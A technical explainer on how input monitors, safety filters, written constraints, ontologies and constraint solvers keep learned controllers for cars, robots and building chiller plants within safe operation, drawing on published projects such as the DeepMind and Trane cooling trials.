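# Input Screening and Constraint Enforcement for Learned Controllers

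## How a learned controller works and what can take it outside safe operation

A learned controller is a program that sends commands to a machine and has learned from data how to choose them. For a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule, such as "brake harder the faster the gap closes". For a learned controller, the engineer picks a flexible function, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its commands match recorded examples or earn a high score in trial runs. Engineers use learned controllers mostly where the input is hard to write rules about, such as the camera images used by self-driving cars and robot arms. The drawback is that there is no written rule to show where the controller stops working.

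Two kinds of safeguard deal with this. Input screening uses a monitor, which compares incoming data with what the controller can handle and raises an alarm when they do not match. Constraint enforcement uses a safety filter, which checks each proposed command against the limits of the machine and its surroundings and changes the command if it could lead to harm. A fallback controller backs up both safeguards. It is a simpler program that engineers trust to take over, for instance by stopping a car in its lane.

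### The control loop

Take a car that drives towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is the set of physical quantities that decide what can happen next, here mainly its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The controller never has the state itself. It has an observation, such as a camera image and a set of laser range readings, and returns a command: so much throttle, so much brake, such an angle of the wheel. The world then adds a disturbance, meaning anything that affects the motion and that the controller did not choose, such as a gust or a wet patch. With *x* for the state, *o* for the observation, *u* for the command, *w* for the disturbance and π for the policy (the learned mapping from observations to commands), one turn of the loop is

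o_t = h(x_t),  u_t = π(o_t),  x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t).

Here *h* stands for the sensors and *f* for the physics. Every command affects the new state, which in turn produces the controller's next observation. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), treats this closed loop as what distinguishes physical systems from purely digital ones.

A disturbance can determine whether a command prevents a crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 33 metres, to stop. A wet surface that halves the deceleration doubles the distance to about 67 metres. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, full braking avoids a crash on the dry road but not on the wet one.

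A policy can be learned by imitation. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network to copy a driving simulator's autopilot by minimising the difference between their commands over about 3.3 hours of recorded driving. The network takes in the last quarter of a second of camera images, laser readings and speed, together with the lane positions for roughly the next 50 metres, and outputs throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times a second. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out commands, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards commands that raise the total reward. This method has no recorded right answers, which also makes it harder to say which situations count as familiar, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and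 Autonomous Systems*.

Imitation has a well-known weakness. Training measures errors on the states that the expert visited, but in use the policy's own commands decide which states come next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the lane centre, where the recordings are thinner. The next error is then likely to be larger, and the car drifts further still. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding error and adds that the expert's recordings are often imperfect to begin with. Kieto cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell that puts a size on the problem:

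J(π) ≤ J(π*) + O(T²ε),

where *J* is the expected cost of a drive, π* the expert, *T* the number of decisions and ε the policy's error rate on the expert's own states. Each of the *T* decisions can go wrong with probability ε, and one wrong decision can spoil up to *T* later ones, hence the square. One minute of driving at 20 commands a second is already 1,200 decisions.

This is a worst case, and results in practice can be much better. Kieto's policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, though these are the author's observations from his own runs, not a logged benchmark. The policy was also alone on the road. The recordings contain no other traffic or pedestrians, and the autopilot braked in only 2% of the training examples, so the policy had little or no experience of closing on an obstacle.

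### Why an unfamiliar input gives no warning

When the policy encounters that obstacle, it multiplies and adds the incoming numbers to produce three outputs, as it does with every input. It has no additional output to signal that an input is unfamiliar. Kieto's code also clips throttle and brake to the range from 0 to 1 and steering to the range from −1 to 1. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the actuators receive a command within the valid range even when the policy's raw output is far outside it.

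Some models output a confidence score with their answer, but the same network computes both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a worrying case in which an image looks valid and the output is numerically confident, but the features that the model's answers normally depend on never became active inside the network.

Monitoring the commands does not necessarily help either. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 trials with clean images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. As a possible warning sign, they measured how much the model's commands disagreed when they jittered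 the image slightly several times. This measure scored 0.496 at picking out the steps shortly before a failure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The same experiment suggests that the network's internal values contain the information even though its outputs don't show it. A simple classifier that read those values scored 0.972, but Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would work in new situations. Developers would still have to build a warning from these values and attach it to the policy.

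### Three boundaries that do not coincide

"Outside safe operation" can mean at least three things, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions the designers built the system for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European aviation regulator EASA's definition, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For road vehicles, the ODD is now part of regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, as summarized in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required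 manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the system would encounter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the ODD for a single feature of the driving system, so a motorway feature and a parking feature in one car can have different domains.

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs from which the training data came. An input that doesn't fit this pattern is out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary is unspecified and hard to draw. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They found no principled way to decide at which step the photographs left the distribution, and they argue that only the training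 examples themselves are unambiguously inside it.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular trained model gives acceptable answers. Guérin and colleagues define it, for a model *f* and a correct answer Ω(*x*) to each input *x*, as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

A learned controller's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives an acceptable command, rather than one that equals a single correct answer, since several commands may be equally good. Retraining the network changes its scope but not the operational design domain (ODD). The scope is the limit that matters to an operator, but nobody can list it in advance, because that would require knowing which commands are acceptable for every possible input.

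Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three cases. Suppose a manufacturer builds a sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) because the designers never meant the system to read it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. The model may also misread a sign that the training data did cover, because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score and those settings worked poorly for that sign. More data might fix the problem with the rare sign, but it would not obviously fix the badly learned one. Checking whether the car is in Europe would not reveal either problem.

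A learned model can also give correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The classifier still labelled most of the moderately brightened photographs correctly, however unfamiliar they looked. When Mahato and Ren shifted the colours in OpenVLA's images, the robot did not fail once in 100 trials. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar will therefore reject some correct outputs, and each unnecessary rejection makes the system less available.

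An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector will also let errors through. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one, which always identifies correctly whether a picture comes from the original test set or from an altered or foreign one, across 27 data sets and two network designs. In most of these tests, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because they occurred on familiar pictures. The percentage does not carry over from image classifiers to controllers, but controllers can also make errors on familiar inputs, so unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error.

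Many papers use "OOD detection" for methods that read a model's internal values or outputs, but Dario and colleagues reserve the term for checks on the input alone. They classify all methods that read the model as monitoring of the model scope. Their usage is clearer because an unusual internal value can result from an unusual input or from a model error on an ordinary one.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

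Inputs can drift away from the training data in two ways. The first is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(*x*) changes while the right answer for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a car trained in daylight may have to drive at night, or a loose camera mount may blur the picture, but the car should still brake for an obstacle. Hodge and colleagues also list a software module that reports the temperature in Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit.

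In a semantic shift, the content changes because something appears that was absent from the training data or a familiar thing takes on a different meaning. For example, a monitor that measures only brightness, contrast and sharpness will pass an image of an overturned lorry across the carriageway in good daylight, because all three are normal. Real events often combine both kinds of shift, as when a car takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge is closed, an example mentioned by Hodge and colleagues.

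Unlike image classifiers, controllers can also be affected by changes in how the world responds to their commands. For reinforcement learning, Hodge and colleagues distinguish these changes from shifts in what the sensors deliver, and give a change in tyre friction as an example. Black ice on the approach to the obstacle can change *f*, the physics in the loop, without changing the camera image, so comparing that image with the training images would not reveal it. Comparing how the car moves with how it should have moved can reveal it, but only after the brakes have failed to slow the car as expected.

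### Abnormal inputs and forbidden commands

A controller can also cause harm when neither the observation nor the physics is unusual. The autopilot that Kieto's policy copied ignored traffic lights and signs while it produced the training data. Red lights are therefore probably familiar to the policy, and when it drives through one, it is copying the expert faithfully. The command is even within the model scope when measured against the autopilot, although it breaks a limit that was never in the data.

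Reinforcement learning can also produce an unsafe controller when the reward leaves out safety. Gao and colleagues report that, on the Safety Gym benchmark, policies trained on reward alone earned high returns but violated the safety constraints.

Some limits are harder to check than a red light because a breach can become unavoidable well before it happens. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is still within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. Similarly, the car cannot stop in time if it is 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, because it needs 33 metres to stop.

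These failures need different safeguards, and neither safeguard can replace the other. An input monitor would not flag the red light. A safety filter needs an accurate position for the obstacle, and if fog has led the perception system to place it at 80 metres when it is at 40, the filter will approve a command it should block.

### The guarded loop

A controller with both kinds of protection goes through the following steps each time it issues a command.

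1. Check the conditions. A monitor compares position, weather, time of day and similar facts with the ODD. It often needs sensors other than the camera, and since it applies stated rules, engineers can verify it in the conventional way.
2. Check the input. A monitor compares the observation with the training data. It should also look at the time stamp, because a frame from two tenths of a second ago looks entirely normal and is four metres out of date at 20 metres per second.
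3. Run the model. Say it proposes light throttle, with the obstacle 38 metres away.
4. Check the model's output. A monitor reads the internal values, the confidence or the command itself and looks for signs that this particular model has gone wrong on this particular input.
5. Filter the command. The car needs 33 metres to stop and covers another four if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. That leaves less than a metre, which is less than the car travels before the next command, so the filter replaces the throttle with full braking.
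6. Fall back, if a monitor has rejected the case or the filter finds no command that it can permit. Any of the checks can send the loop straight here.

The monitors follow the order used by Dario and colleagues. Checks on conditions and input can run before the model because they do not need its output, while checks on the output must run afterward. Dario and colleagues saw another reason to screen the input early when they tried the sequence on a runway detector. A badly corrupted image can disrupt both the model and a monitor that reads the model's internal values, because that monitor depends on the model.

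The filter comes after the monitors, but in the scheme that Gao and colleagues describe, it checks every command whether or not an alarm has sounded. It can therefore block a command to run the red light even without an alarm, provided that its rules cover red lights. An alarm has no effect unless some component has the authority to act on it. The fallback must be an action the car can still carry out from where it is, with whatever sensors still work.

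## Writing down the limits of safe operation

Most of the rules for a safety filter start out as the know-how of the people who run a machine. A program needs each rule written as a comparison between numbers it can obtain, and safety engineers have a method for converting know-how into this form. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) gives an unusually frank account of what happened, including what went wrong, when DeepMind, Google and the building-controls provider Trane had to write down 83 limits for a learned controller.

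### From a hazard to a measurable condition

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from harm. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a wrecked machine, and then the hazards that could lead to them. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the next step is to invert each hazard into a constraint, a condition that prevents the hazard as long as the system meets it. The analyst then assigns each constraint to a component or person to enforce.

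"Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method to reinforcement learning and keep its three criteria. A hazard is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it is a state the designers never want, as opposed to one the system must pass through to do its job. Take the car that approaches a stationary obstacle. "The brakes are worn" describes a component, and "there is an obstacle on the road" describes the surroundings. "The car is moving fast" is normal on a motorway. "The car is closer to an obstacle than the distance it needs to stop" meets all three criteria, and inverting it gives

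d ≥ v·t_r + v²/2a,

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *t_r* the time the brakes take to respond and *a* the deceleration.

Senczyszyn and colleagues work through the example of a drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its operating requirements limit its speed to 15 metres per second and require it to stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. They identify three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. But they list only two constraints, both about separation. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

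A rule for what happens after a breach is worth copying, but in this case it would take effect very late. At 15 metres per second the drone covers 0.25 metres in about 17 milliseconds, so the limit has to apply to its predicted position as well as its current one. The hazard of an excessive manoeuvre has no constraint, and "excessive" still needs to be defined by a tilt angle or an acceleration. Reviewers can catch gaps like this by checking that each hazard has at least one constraint and that each constraint has a number.

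The number in a limit needs a unit, and the program needs to have that unit too. In the cooling project, some sensors reported in different units from the constants in the constraint definitions. A limit of 45 °F is about 7 °C, so a program that compared Celsius readings of chilled water with the bare number 45 would almost never find a violation.

The constraint also needs to specify timing, because a rule that only limits how hard a car may brake does not catch a brake command that comes a second late. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives sentence templates for this, such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G". The templates follow from the ways a command can cause a hazard: the controller may fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it too early, too late or out of order, or hold it for too long or too short.

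Finally, the constraint should name the sensor that supplies the value, since two thermometers in the same water can disagree once one drifts. Luo and colleagues tied each limit on a reading to one specific sensor, and used only sensors whose readings the controller's commands could affect. The second restriction is sensible because no command can, for example, keep the outdoor temperature below 35 °C. A limit of that kind belongs in the operational design domain.

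### Hard and soft limits

A hard constraint may never be broken, while breaking a soft constraint only carries a cost. Limits also differ in the period over which they apply. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, set out the main forms. Let *h*(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) measure how far one step of operation exceeds a limit. An instantaneous constraint applies to every step:

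h(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) ≤ 0 for all t.

A cumulative constraint limits only the expected total, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight:

E[ Σ γ^t h(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) ] ≤ ε.

A probabilistic constraint requires the total to stay within ε with at least a stated probability ζ:

P[ Σ h(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) ≤ ε ] ≥ ζ.

A limit can also apply to the average per step, but this can permit short, harmful extremes. A server room that spends 55 minutes at 24 °C and five minutes at 36 °C has an hourly average of exactly 25 °C. It meets an average limit of 25 °C, yet the heat may still have damaged servers. The form of a limit should therefore depend on how the harm occurs. Su and colleagues note that most limits in a power network must hold at every instant, although operators may tolerate a brief excess on certain voltages or line capacities.

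Many developers put their limits into the reward that the controller receives during training, but Su and colleagues point out that such penalties can encourage compliance but cannot guarantee it. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) trained a controller for four chillers, the machines that cool water for a building's air conditioning, at an Australian university. They classed two constraints as hard: cooling output had to match demand, and the water returning to the chillers had to stay between 6.56 and 14 °C. The reward penalised only the most important constraint that the controller was breaking, and it turned positive only once the controller met all the hard ones. This is a neat way to teach priorities, but the reward plays no part after training, and nothing in the method then stops a command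 that breaks a limit, even one classed as hard.

In a two-month evaluation, apparently on a model of the plant, Musgrave and colleagues' controller used 28% less electricity than the existing rules. It also ran chillers below their 20% minimum load more often than those rules did. Musgrave and colleagues had classed this limit as soft, and they say the breaches were short and came when demand was below 300 kW. The three large chillers are rated at 1,700 kW each, so their minimum load is 340 kW. Only the small fourth chiller could run within the limit when demand was below 300 kW, which may explain the breaches.

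Soft limits can hold up well in practice. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The air in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their cooling, had to stay below 25 °C. For each sensor, the training reward subtracted a multiple of

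ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

with *T* for the measured temperature and ρ for the threshold. This term is close to zero when the air is five degrees below the threshold, reaches 0.69 at the threshold and then rises by roughly one for every further degree, so the controller already pays a little for getting near the limit. Over more than 2,000 hours it improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14% to 21% without a single temperature violation.

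That is good evidence for those two rooms, but it is not a guarantee for a hotter day or a failed fan. The operator did not treat it as one, and at first let the controller run only four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, and then all of them. On a small test rig with a stricter limit of 22 °C, two other learning methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), reports that a controller that first learned by imitation, and whose commands a separate step then corrected, had far fewer thermal violations than one that relied on reward penalties. A hard limit needs a component that checks it during operation.

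### Commands can be checked, readings have to be predicted

How good that check can be depends on what the limit is about. A limit on a command has the form

u_min ≤ u_t ≤ u_max.

The program checks the proposed command *u_t* before sending it. If a chiller's temperature target may not exceed 42 °F and the proposed target is 43 °F, the program discards the proposal. If the code is correct, the controller will never issue a forbidden command.

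A limit on readings has the form

max(o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H}) ≤ L,

where *H* is the number of future readings it covers. None of these readings exists yet when the controller has to choose. They will depend on the command, but also on the weather, on how many people walk into the building and on how the equipment responds. The program can only compare a prediction with *L*, so the guarantee is no better than the prediction. Su and colleagues describe the same split in power networks, where it is straightforward to restrict the range of a command and hard to keep the resulting voltages and currents within bounds, because the network responds to commands in a complicated, nonlinear way.

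Even for commands, the guarantee is limited. A temperature command sets only a target, which the chiller's own controller then tries to reach. In the cooling project, the building management system could also change a command before passing it to the equipment.

A command limit can also create a prediction problem. To avoid excessive cycling, one rule in the project prohibited chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. A program can enforce this by checking a log of past commands. But before it switches a chiller off, it has to predict whether the remaining ones can carry the load for the next two hours, because it cannot reverse the command during that time.

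The limits below, from the building-cooling and data-centre projects, show how much the entries in such a list can differ.

| Limit | Period | Source of the value | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller temperature target between 40 and 52 °F | Each command, every 5 minutes | The command itself | The program generates no command outside the range |
| Chillers switch at most once every 2 hours | Any 2 hours | Log of commands | Hand-written rules choose the number of chillers |
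| Chilled water supply at most 45 °F | The next 15 minutes | Prediction for the main supply sensor | The program discards commands predicted to break the limit |
| Cold-aisle air below 25 °C | Continuous operation | Sensors in the aisles | Penalty in the training reward |

### The cooling system in two buildings

The project controlled two chiller plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both already had a rule-based controller from Trane. Every five minutes, the learned controller took in 50 observations, which the engineers had selected from 176 measurements, and chose a command with 12 dimensions. The dimensions included the temperature target of each chiller, the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers in use, and the flow of water through the condensers. The controller's objective was to minimise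 energy use. There were 59 constraints on the commands and 24 on the readings.

Luo and colleagues chose a compromise between soft and hard limits on readings. Their controller meets the limits whenever its predictions are right. The managers could accept small violations, but a soft limit would have required a penalty, and nobody could say how many kilowatt-hours a degree over the limit was worth. A hard limit on future readings was impossible to guarantee.

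Ten neural networks with the same structure made the predictions. Each started from different random numbers and received the training data in a different order. Each network took the 50 observations and a possible command as input, and estimated the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. It also estimated the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 constrained readings in that time, depending on whether the limit was a maximum or a minimum. The engineers retrained the networks daily on the plant's own records, and the controller used them in each cycle.

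1. Generate commands. The program divides the range of each dimension into steps and combines them, mostly near the current settings and occasionally further away. It applies the command limits one dimension at a time, so it can drop a forbidden combination before multiplying it with everything else. Even a coarse grid would contain about ten million combinations without the limits. With them, about 100,000 valid commands remain, and if there are more, the program thins them out at random.
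2. Predict the results. For each command, the program calculates the average μ of the ten networks' predictions and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the networks disagree.
3. Discard commands that come too close to a limit. For an upper limit *L*, a command stays in only if μ + ασ ≤ L, with α set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction 44.4. If the networks nearly agree and σ is 0.3, the sum is 44.7 and the command stays. If σ is 0.9, the sum is 45.3 and the program discards it.
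4. Choose among the rest. In 95% of cycles, the program takes the command with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the standard deviation as a margin. In the other 5%, it experiments. It picks at random, with better odds for commands that might save energy and about which the networks disagree. This produces informative data, and since the discarded commands are already gone, the experiments also respect the predicted limits.
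5. Send the command, or hand over. If no command has survived, Trane's rule-based controller takes over the plant.

The program had one minute to do all of this. The two-hour switching rule extended far beyond the networks' 15-minute horizon, so the engineers wrote separate rules for choosing the number of chillers and left the other dimensions to the search. They gave up on controlling the order in which chillers take turns, because its effects develop over weeks.

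The margin in step 3 is smaller than it looks. If σ were the true spread of a bell-shaped prediction error, a command that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six. But σ measures how much the ten networks disagree, not how wrong they are, and networks that learned from the same records can all be wrong in the same way. Something like this happened early in the project. The rule-based controller had issued many of the same commands throughout the historical data, so the networks learned to predict from the observations and ignore the commands. Such a network predicts the same water temperature for every command, so step 3 can't distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones.

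The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores, because networks that ignored the commands still predicted the old data well. The engineers found it by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

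### Results of the trials

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned and the rule-based controller running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so savings might be larger at an average plant. But the trials took place between seasons (the published data for one trial run from July to the start of November 2021), and savings were smaller when it was hot and the load was high.

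The learned controller could not break the command limits, since it never generated a command outside them. Luo and colleagues report that in one of the two trials it kept the limits on readings most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller's. This is a fairly weak standard, because the old controller broke some of the limits too, and the rate does not measure how far a reading strayed or for how long. The trials also did not show how much the margin in step 3 helped, because each variant of the controller would have needed its own long run on the real plant.

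As a further safeguard, the system automatically returned the plant to the old controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Staff at Trane or on the development team could also switch the learned controller off at any time. In effect, such a limit needs two numbers, one that the learned controller is meant to stay within and a wider one that triggers the return to the old controller.

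### Rules that nobody could list

Compiling the list of constraints was the harder problem. Facility managers could look at a situation and tell at once whether something was wrong with it, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance, in mathematical form. The 83 constraints came out of many discussions with them and with Trane.

Some of the constraints were intricate. Luo and colleagues print one for a temperature *T*:

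T ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂) ) ) ).

The rule is easier to read with numbers, which are invented here. In this example, *o₁* is the outdoor temperature, and the water may be at 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside (*l₁* and *l₂*) and at 42 °F when it is 80 °F outside (*h₁* and *h₂*). A straight line connects the two points, and the inner *min* and *max* keep the result between 42 and 50. The rule then adds three degrees of tolerance and applies a fixed ceiling *h₃*, here 48 °F. On a 70-degree day the line gives 46, the tolerance raises it to 49, and the ceiling lowers it to 48. On a 90-degree day the limit is 45. An experienced operator may know this as "colder water when it's hot out, within reason". Several of the values could also change over time, because they were measurements or settings the manager had chosen.

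Rules that were individually reasonable could also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose each running chiller needs at least 1,800 gallons of condenser water a minute, no pump may deliver more than 2,400, and one of the three pumps is off for maintenance. If the load requires three chillers, they need 5,400 gallons a minute, but the two remaining pumps can supply only 4,800. The project's engineers discovered such conflicts when the controller produced no command in some cycles. They had to work out which rules clashed and ask Trane which ones the plant needed.

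Other limits were too tight. The engineers found some because the old controller was also breaking them. They found others by comparing the two controllers' choices, which showed that the old one sometimes took actions that the constraints forbade to the new one. They worked with Trane to relax these limits. The comparison is an easy way to find doubtful rules, but it can't show whether the rule or the old controller is wrong. If the old controller has broken a rule for years, the rule may be needlessly strict or the plant may have avoided trouble only by luck, and only someone who knows why the rule exists can tell which.

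Missing rules are harder to find than excessively strict ones, which leave traces such as an empty list of commands. A missing rule leaves no trace until the controller does something the rule would have forbidden. People recognise a bad command more easily than they can describe it beforehand, so one remedy is to let them review real proposals before the controller has any authority. *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), by the vendor Phaidra, describes a month-long trial in 2021 at a drug factory's chiller plant. Staff carried out the learned controller's recommendations by hand and explained which ones they had not followed. Each such explanation could become a new constraint. Phaidra reports that by the end of 2022, learned controllers were running the site's four plants by themselves 84% of the time on average.

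The Japanese manufacturer ENEOS Materials spent longer on this step. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes a learned controller for a purification tower where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. It then ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover and has been in routine use for more than four years. The account comes from a talk by an ENEOS manager, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS.

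The learned controller at ENEOS works within rule-based limits, and the plant's older alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block or stop an unsafe operation) remain active. These older devices make an incomplete list of limits less dangerous because they do not depend on what the project team remembered to write down. They do not protect against hazards they were not built for.

A list that is correct at first can also go out of date. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of equipment that loses efficiency with age. A constraint that energy supplied must equal energy used contains an efficiency figure for each machine, and once a boiler falls below its figure, the program approves commands that leave a shortfall. In a simulated energy system, the program re-estimated such relations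 from new data, and the resulting controller also performed slightly better than one with fixed constraints. Software can reasonably update a boiler's efficiency this way, but it should not use operating data to change a 45 °F ceiling on the water supply without the manager's consent, because that ceiling is a decision about what the building needs.

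## Encoding the limits in an ontology and solving for permitted commands

When the rules in the cooling project left no permitted command, engineers had to work out by hand which rules clashed. Software can do much of this work if the rules are in a suitable form. Rules about equipment and its condition, such as "a chiller under maintenance must not run", fit well into an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules they obey. Arithmetic rules, such as "the running chillers must together cover the load", suit a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet every condition on a list or proves that none exist.

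### Deriving the rules that apply now

An ontology contains classes of things, such as chillers and work orders, and relations between things, such as a work order covering a chiller. It also contains facts about which classes particular things belong to and how those things are related, and rules for deriving new facts from existing ones.

Take an invented plant with three chillers, where a technician has opened work order 17 for the third. The ontology contains the facts

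chiller(C3), workOrder(W17), covers(W17, C3), open(W17)

and the rules

covers(w, x) and open(w) → underMaintenance(x)

underMaintenance(x) → unavailable(x)

dependsOn(x, y) and unavailable(y) → unavailable(x).

A reasoner is a program that applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. Here it derives that chiller 3 is under maintenance and therefore unavailable, although nobody entered either fact. If the work order covered the chiller's only pump instead, the reasoner would use the rule about dependence to derive that the chiller is unavailable. The letters *w*, *x* and *y* stand for any object, so the rules will also apply to a fourth chiller as soon as someone adds one.

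A reasoner can also find contradictions. Suppose the ontology declares that nothing can be both running and under maintenance. If a work order lists chiller 3 as under maintenance while a meter shows it drawing current, the reasoner reports an inconsistency, but it can't determine whether the meter or the work order is wrong.

In *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, Zaki built an ontology of this kind for Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Its classes cover the robot's hardware and software, and its relations include which part connects to which and which fault can overheat another part. One rule assigns the left motor to a state by comparing its live temperature with a reference value. After each change, a reasoner checks that the whole ontology is still consistent.

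Writing a rule in logic doesn't enforce it, however. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) expressed safety knowledge in first-order logic, which can make statements about every object of a kind. A typical rule is

for every hazard *i*: lb ≤ ‖s − hazard_i‖,

where *s* is the robot's position and *lb* the smallest permitted distance. During training, a neural network predicted the next state, and the learner received a reward of 1 if that state obeyed the rule and 0 if it didn't. In simulated robot tasks the constraint satisfaction score was 95%, against 83% for the best of the other methods. That is a clear improvement, but still too low for a hard constraint.

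One of the distance rules that Barez and colleagues print has its inequality reversed, so as written it requires the robot to stay close to every unsafe place. A reasoner would not detect the error, because the reversed rule contradicts nothing else. Engineers can catch such errors by testing each rule on a few situations they already know to be safe or unsafe.

### Finding commands that obey the rules

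A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which combinations are allowed. *Learning to Rank Propagators in Constraint Programming* (Lojović and Nikolić, 2026) gives a minimal example: if two variables must differ and one of them is 3, the other cannot be 3. Removing impossible values is called propagation. Removing one value may allow others to be removed, so the solver repeats this until nothing changes or some variable has no values left. If several values remain for a variable, the solver searches by trying one, propagating again, and going back if that leads to a contradiction.

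In the invented plant, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the cooling output of the three chillers. Each can supply between 0 and 400 kW in steps of 50, which gives nine values per chiller and 729 combinations. The load is 600 kW:

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 600.

The reasoner has derived that chiller 3 is unavailable, so a small translation program adds the constraint q₃ = 0. The other two chillers must now supply the whole load. Neither can exceed 400 kW, so each must supply at least 200 kW, and propagation removes all lower values. The search then tries q₁ = 200, and propagation leaves only q₂ = 400, which gives the first solution. The other values of q₁ give four more, from q₁ = 250 and q₂ = 350 to q₁ = 400 and q₂ = 200.

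The ontology supplies the constraints that currently apply, and the solver finds the commands that meet them. The solver does the kilowatt arithmetic without any representation of work orders, which the reasoner handles. When the technician closes the order, the constraint q₃ = 0 disappears without anyone editing the formulas.

The learned controller can act before or after the solver. It can propose a command, which the program accepts only if it meets all the constraints, or it can choose one of the solver's five solutions, such as the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Either way, the solver guarantees only that a command meets the constraints it received, not that the chillers will deliver 600 kW.

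### When the rules leave no solution

On a hot afternoon the load rises to 900 kW. Chiller 2 can supply at most 400 kW, so chiller 1 would have to supply at least 500 kW, which is more than its limit. One round of propagation empties chiller 1's domain, which proves that no solution exists.

To repair the situation, the operator needs to know which rules conflict. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines the usual target, an irreducible infeasible subsystem, as a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one is removed. A common way to find one is a deletion filter, which removes one rule at a time and runs the solver again. If there is still no solution, the rule was not needed for the conflict and stays out. Otherwise, the filter puts it back.

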